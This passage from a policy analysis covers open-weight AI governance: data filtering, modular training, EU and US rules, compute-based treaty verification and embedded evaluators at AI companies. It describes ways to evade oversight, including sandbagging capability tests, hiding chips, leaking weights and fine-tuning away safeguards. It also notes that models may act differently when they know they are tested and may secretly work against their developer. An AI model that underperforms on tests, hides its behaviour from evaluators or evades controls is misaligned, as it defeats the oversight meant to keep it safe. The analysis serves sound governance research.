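A model can't reveal what it never learned, so developers can try removing dangerous material from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out documents related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models performed about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering can also leave much of the knowledge in place. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, it reduced a model's above-chance score on questions about weapons of mass destruction by only about a third.

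Moonshot has tried this near the frontier. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That doubled the model's failure rate, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the removal cancelled just a sixth of the improvement. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which customers want and Moonshot had no reason to remove. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is more specialised, so removing it probably does less harm to a model's other skills.

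Modular training aims to collect dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. The developer could then publish the rest and offer the complete model only to vetted users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this. Restoring the removed knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did when a common unlearning method had been applied to a finished model. The largest model tested had about 250 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for frontier models. Amodei nonetheless cited a version of modular training that Anthropic developed with the company AE Studio as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

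A developer can also delay publication until it has learned how people use the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with more openness for those shown to be safe. Meta has done something similar by selling its Muse Spark models before publishing one, and it promises to update a model's risk report when the model moves from closed to open release. Even a few months' delay would seriously hurt a developer that publishes mainly to attract attention, such as Moonshot, because other free models might overtake its own.

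### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of most open models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not the weights are public. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model, but that would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

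The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, has its own marginal-risk rule. Williams and colleagues read it as letting a developer relax protection of a model's weights if comparable open models already exist. They found it less clear whether the same reasoning can justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

Thresholds based on computing power tend to favour trailing developers, who need less of it to reach a given ability. Moonshot's published figures for Kimi K2, its 2025 model, imply that training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a third of the EU threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but it has to do so case by case.

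California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its training-compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's and makes no exception for open weights. Developers above it with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't specify how safe a model must be, so that depends largely on the companies' own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a wider trend of legislators treating these frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable. A company whose published framework contains a marginal-risk clause could relax its safeguards under that clause and still be following the framework. OpenAI now uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with the Californian and European rules, and keeps its Preparedness Framework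 as its broader internal policy.

Federal testing in the United States is officially voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But the government forced Anthropic's withdrawal that month and also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's analysis called the result a licensing system in practice. Tech Policy Press argued that the government's review, and any later law, should explicitly include open-weight models, though it acknowledged that some of the most disturbing incidents so far had involved closed models.

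Congress has not yet made testing mandatory. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October was weaker because the government would have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates preferred the main bill before Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

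The leaders of the other two top American developers also want outside testing, but they differ on who should run it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Hassabis favours an industry-funded body under federal supervision, which would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman prefers a US-led international forum that certifies companies and countries.

### Does broad access help defenders?

Amodei and the companies behind the open-weights letter agree more than their dispute suggests. In a statement Anthropic published in July, he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but full exemptions for weaker ones from universities and start-ups. The letter's signers argued that open models make it easier to develop safeguards, and that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei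 thought the opposite was at least as likely.

Evidence from hacking gives some support to both sides. A company can use a free model to search its own software for flaws without sending its code to anyone, and thousands of small organisations may never qualify for restricted access to the best closed models. But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Epoch AI found in October that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. It did so for six Firefox releases. Attackers with such a model have the advantage when a fix becomes public before it reaches users, as happened here.

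Software makers can shorten that delay, so the balance isn't permanent. But the delay may last for years on older phones and industrial machines that rarely receive updates. OpenAI describes the present as a brief period in which defenders have a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. The lag between closed and open models helps defenders as long as they can use the best closed models during that time. This is an argument for giving defenders early access and publishing the weights later.

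The argument for testing before publication is stronger in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Broad access to AI might speed up vaccine research, but most of that benefit would come from laboratories that a developer could vet. It is uncertain how much current models help an amateur, and the tests would measure this.

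An American testing law could stop Meta or Amazon from publishing a dangerous model, but not a Chinese developer. People who downloaded the model illegally would be the least likely to respect a ban on using it. If only American developers faced the tests, China might supply even more of the free models. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to limits on biological weapons because an engineered pandemic would threaten it too. Moonshot has already removed some hacking ability from a model it meant to give away, so at least one Chinese developer will accept a lower score for safety.

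## Can compliance be checked when capable models are widely held?

Inspectors could probably catch a large forbidden training run, because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. They would have little chance of catching someone who downloads a strong open-weight model and trains it a little further. But a developer that publishes its models immediately hides less from its rivals than one that keeps its best model private for months.

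### What an agreement could limit

| Limit on | How to check it | How a cheat might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Count chips, inspect data centres, read the records of each run | Hide chips, or train an existing model further |
| **Capability** | Have outsiders test the model | Make the model do badly on the tests, or improve it afterwards |
| **Release** | Watch for new weights online | Leak the weights and blame a thief |
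| **Automated research** | Place evaluators inside the company | Describe the work as something else |

Most proposals start with computing power, because inspectors can count chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a draft treaty based on this approach. It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval, and it would monitor them. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored building.

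Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them.

Inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit suggested in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that each chip should occasionally save a copy of the weights it is working on, and that developers should keep records of how they produced those weights. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a secret training run. Each chip in the sample has a 1% chance of holding evidence, so a sample of 300 would expose the run about 95% of the time.

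*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could oversee projects that use thousands of advanced chips. It concludes that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. But when the paper was published, many of these technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

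Scher and colleagues would therefore start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, while engineers worked on tamper-resistant mechanisms that would require fewer visits. A mechanism that worked only on new chips would take time to spread. With the world's stock of computing power doubling every year, half of it would still lack the mechanism after one year, and a quarter after two. They think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also concede that the political will is missing.

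### Why rivals refuse inspectors

States may reject inspections that would work. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, although doing so would save both sides money, because inspections often can't show that a state is complying without revealing enough to endanger it. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors who searched hard enough to find hidden weapons could also learn how Saddam Hussein's government protected itself, at a time when the United States wanted it gone.

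An invented example shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a state gains 3 by cheating undetected and loses 5 if caught. On average, it gains nothing by cheating if the chance of detection, *p*, is at least 37.5%. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 2 to the state, but that inspections good enough to detect cheating with probability *p* expose secrets worth 4*p*. The state will then accept inspections only if *p* is 50% or less, so any value between 37.5% and 50% works. If inspections instead expose secrets worth 8*p*, the state will accept them only if *p* is 25% or less, which is too low to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible.

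American developers would worry that inspectors might pass their training methods to China. A Chinese developer might have chips obtained in breach of American export controls, and an honest count of them would help the United States cut off the supply. A map of either country's data centres could also be used to choose targets for an attack.

Vaynman and Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when the military and civilian uses of a technology look alike and both sectors depend on it. The same AI chips can run a chatbot or a model that plans a cyberattack, so inspectors would have to look closely at a large part of the civilian economy.

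Open release reduces part of this problem, because a developer that has published its weights has fewer secrets left to expose. In the example, publication might reduce the loss from inspections from 8*p* to 4*p*, which makes an agreement possible. But if free models also let people cheat with far fewer chips, inspectors would have to search more places to be as likely to catch them. If the extra searching exposed twice as much, the loss would return to 8*p*.

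### How far 16 chips can go

Training a model takes roughly six calculations per token for each parameter used to process that token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Training it further on 10 billion tokens, somewhat more text than the whole English Wikipedia, would take about 2 × 10²¹ calculations.

The leading developers don't publish how much computing they use to train their newest models. A rough guess based on the long-term trend is that a frontier run in 2026 takes 10²⁷ calculations, which would be about half a million times as many as that further training takes.

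The next table shows how long each job would take on 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. Each chip is assumed to do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Job | Calculations | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Train Kimi K2 further on 300 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 hours |
| Train Kimi K2 further on 10 billion tokens | 2 × 10²¹ | 3.5 days |
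| Reach the draft treaty's monitoring threshold | 10²² | 18 days |
| Reach its ban | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| Train Kimi K2 from scratch | 3 × 10²⁴ | 15 years |
| Train a frontier model | 10²⁷ | 5,000 years |

Fitting so large a model on 16 chips requires memory-saving methods, but these are widely available. The first two jobs are far below the treaty's thresholds.

Further training on this scale won't turn an old model into a frontier one, but it can remove safeguards or add a specialised skill. It therefore threatens rules against misuse more than a slowdown at the frontier.

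A larger amount of further training can do much more. DeepSeek made R1, its reasoning model, by training its earlier V3 model further. DeepSeek reports that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours and the extra training took 147,000, about 5% as many. If the calculations were in the same proportion, the extra training took roughly 2 × 10²³ calculations. That is above the draft treaty's monitoring threshold but well below the level it bans, provided the ban counts only new calculations.

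A stricter rule could also count the original training. Scher and colleagues put R1's total at about 4 × 10²⁴, so under that rule nobody could change R1, even to correct a fault. Such a rule would be almost impossible to enforce. If someone used 100 chips out of a million, inspectors would have to sample about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Inspectors might also mistake some training for ordinary use. R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for the successful attempts. Much of this training therefore consists of running the model, which is also what chips do when they serve customers.

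Free weights also give more countries a starting point. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expect the next country to catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but didn't bind anyone else. A country that starts from Kimi K3.1 Pro should need less time than one that starts from nothing, though it would still need many chips to go beyond the frontier.

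The draft treaty would ban training above a computing limit that several models anyone can already download exceeded. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, took about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Someone with a copy could therefore start from a model that the treaty would not allow them to train, and no inspector could find every copy. An agreement would have to treat the abilities of existing open models as permanently available and limit only what comes next.

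Even a limit on new training would weaken over time, because better methods produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into such methods, drawing on countries' experience with nuclear and chemical weapons research. But a promising idea for training a model can fit in an email, and publishing strong models lets many more people test it.

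### What published weights prove

Anyone can test a published model without its developer's permission. American officials can test a new Kimi model on their own computers, and Chinese officials can do the same with one of Meta's. If one team's results look wrong, another team can repeat the tests.

But publishing a model proves only that its developer has reached at least that level of capability. An agreement to limit capability requires proof that the developer has gone no further. A developer could publish one model and keep a better one private, as Alibaba has done with Qwen.

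Testers also learn little about how the developer made the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of a finished model are insufficient. A model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, many risks depend on the company's procedures, and a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo tests AI models for deception and offers its own staff as embedded evaluators, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, the third problem affects tests of open and closed models equally.

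### How late is too late?

Cheating can be profitable even if everyone will eventually find out. In an extension of their model of pacing, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that firms deploy each model after a fixed lag, *L*, and that rivals learn about it only then. Two evenly matched firms have agreed to advance at *g*, the speed of safety research. If one secretly races at speed 1, it gains 1 − *g* on the other per unit of time. The other starts racing once it finds out, but it can't recover the lost ground. The cheat keeps a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), and the extra profit it brings, until a disaster ends both firms' profits. If *g* is 0.5 and *L* is six months, that lead is three months.

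Pacing fails at any lag when the risk of disaster is low, and survives any lag when the risk is high enough. In the middle range, pacing can survive only if *L* is no longer than a critical value, *L*\*. With a constant disaster rate λ, the condition in the paper simplifies to

1/*a* − (1/*a* − 1/*b*)e^(−*aL*) ≤ 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

where *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ. As before, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is how fast its rival's progress lowers it, and *r* is the discount rate. The left side is the value of cheating and the right side is the value of pacing, both relative to current profit. A longer lag raises only the left side.

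The next table gives *L*\* for α = 2, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, the values used in the earlier section. The β = 1.8 column represents a commoditized market, in which a rival's progress hurts a firm almost as much as its own progress helps it.

| Disaster rate per year | Longest lag if β = 1 | Longest lag if β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | Pacing fails at any lag | 1.0 months |
| **0.6** | 1.1 months | 3.1 months |
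| **0.9** | 7.3 months | 8.4 months |

Commoditization gives inspectors more time in every row, because it makes the race that follows detection worth less to both firms.

Suppose that a leader keeps each model internal for 114 days, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos, while a laggard publishes at once. (This goes beyond the paper, which gives both firms the same lag.) The leader would notice cheating by the laggard almost immediately, but the laggard would need nearly four months to notice cheating by the leader. If the disaster rate is 0.6, that is too long in either column, so the laggard would have good reason to doubt the leader's promise, and therefore to race. At a rate of 0.9, it would find out soon enough. The laggard's own openness doesn't help, because it needs to see the leader's unreleased work.

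Fudenberg and Koh point out that evaluators inside a company could shorten the lag by reporting progress before deployment, but they would have to report quickly. At a disaster rate of 0.6, evaluators who took 11 weeks would be fast enough only in the commoditized market. Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so faster reporting makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

This version of the model assumes that a hidden AI system is harmless until the firm deploys it. But OpenAI's breach in July involved an internal research prototype, which shows that a system can cause harm before deployment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. An evaluator who relied on OpenAI's reports would have learned of the connection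 no earlier than OpenAI did.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay called embedded evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify promises to pace AI development. They would check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He committed Anthropic to the idea on 12 September. By 15 October, a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Companies can therefore arrange this kind of checking within a month or two, much faster than anyone could redesign chips.

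*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

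OpenAI's terms are narrower. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date.

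METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company might trust METR's account of the other without seeing the other's secrets. But neither company's terms with METR include checking a joint speed limit, because the two haven't agreed on one.

METR's experience at Anthropic suggests how hard that job would be. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR saw internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but it didn't have unrestricted access. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

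Suppose one of the legal speed limits Amodei wants allowed a company to go at most 1.5 times as fast as before. METR's main estimate would put Anthropic over the limit. But METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic and a regulator could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the company had broken the law.

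Something like this has already happened with a voluntary threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The 11-week study also ran into Coe and Vaynman's problem. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. That may satisfy readers who trust METR, but a Chinese official would have to trust an American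 non-profit's account of an American company.

Independence matters for the same reason. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. It also asks each company to admit several organisations and let them report their disagreements. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four choices, mainly supplies findings that OpenAI's own researchers will use to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives a rival weaker evidence of whether OpenAI is keeping a promise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

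None of these evaluators can check what is happening in another country. METR could report that Anthropic had kept to an agreed pace and still know nothing about Moonshot's next model or a secret Chinese government project. Chinese officials would have the same doubts about a secret American project. Each country would have to admit evaluators the other trusted, who could inspect only the sites they knew about. To find undeclared data centres, governments would have to rely on intelligence, chip sales and electricity use. Those methods might reveal a building with 100,000 chips but probably not a room with 16.
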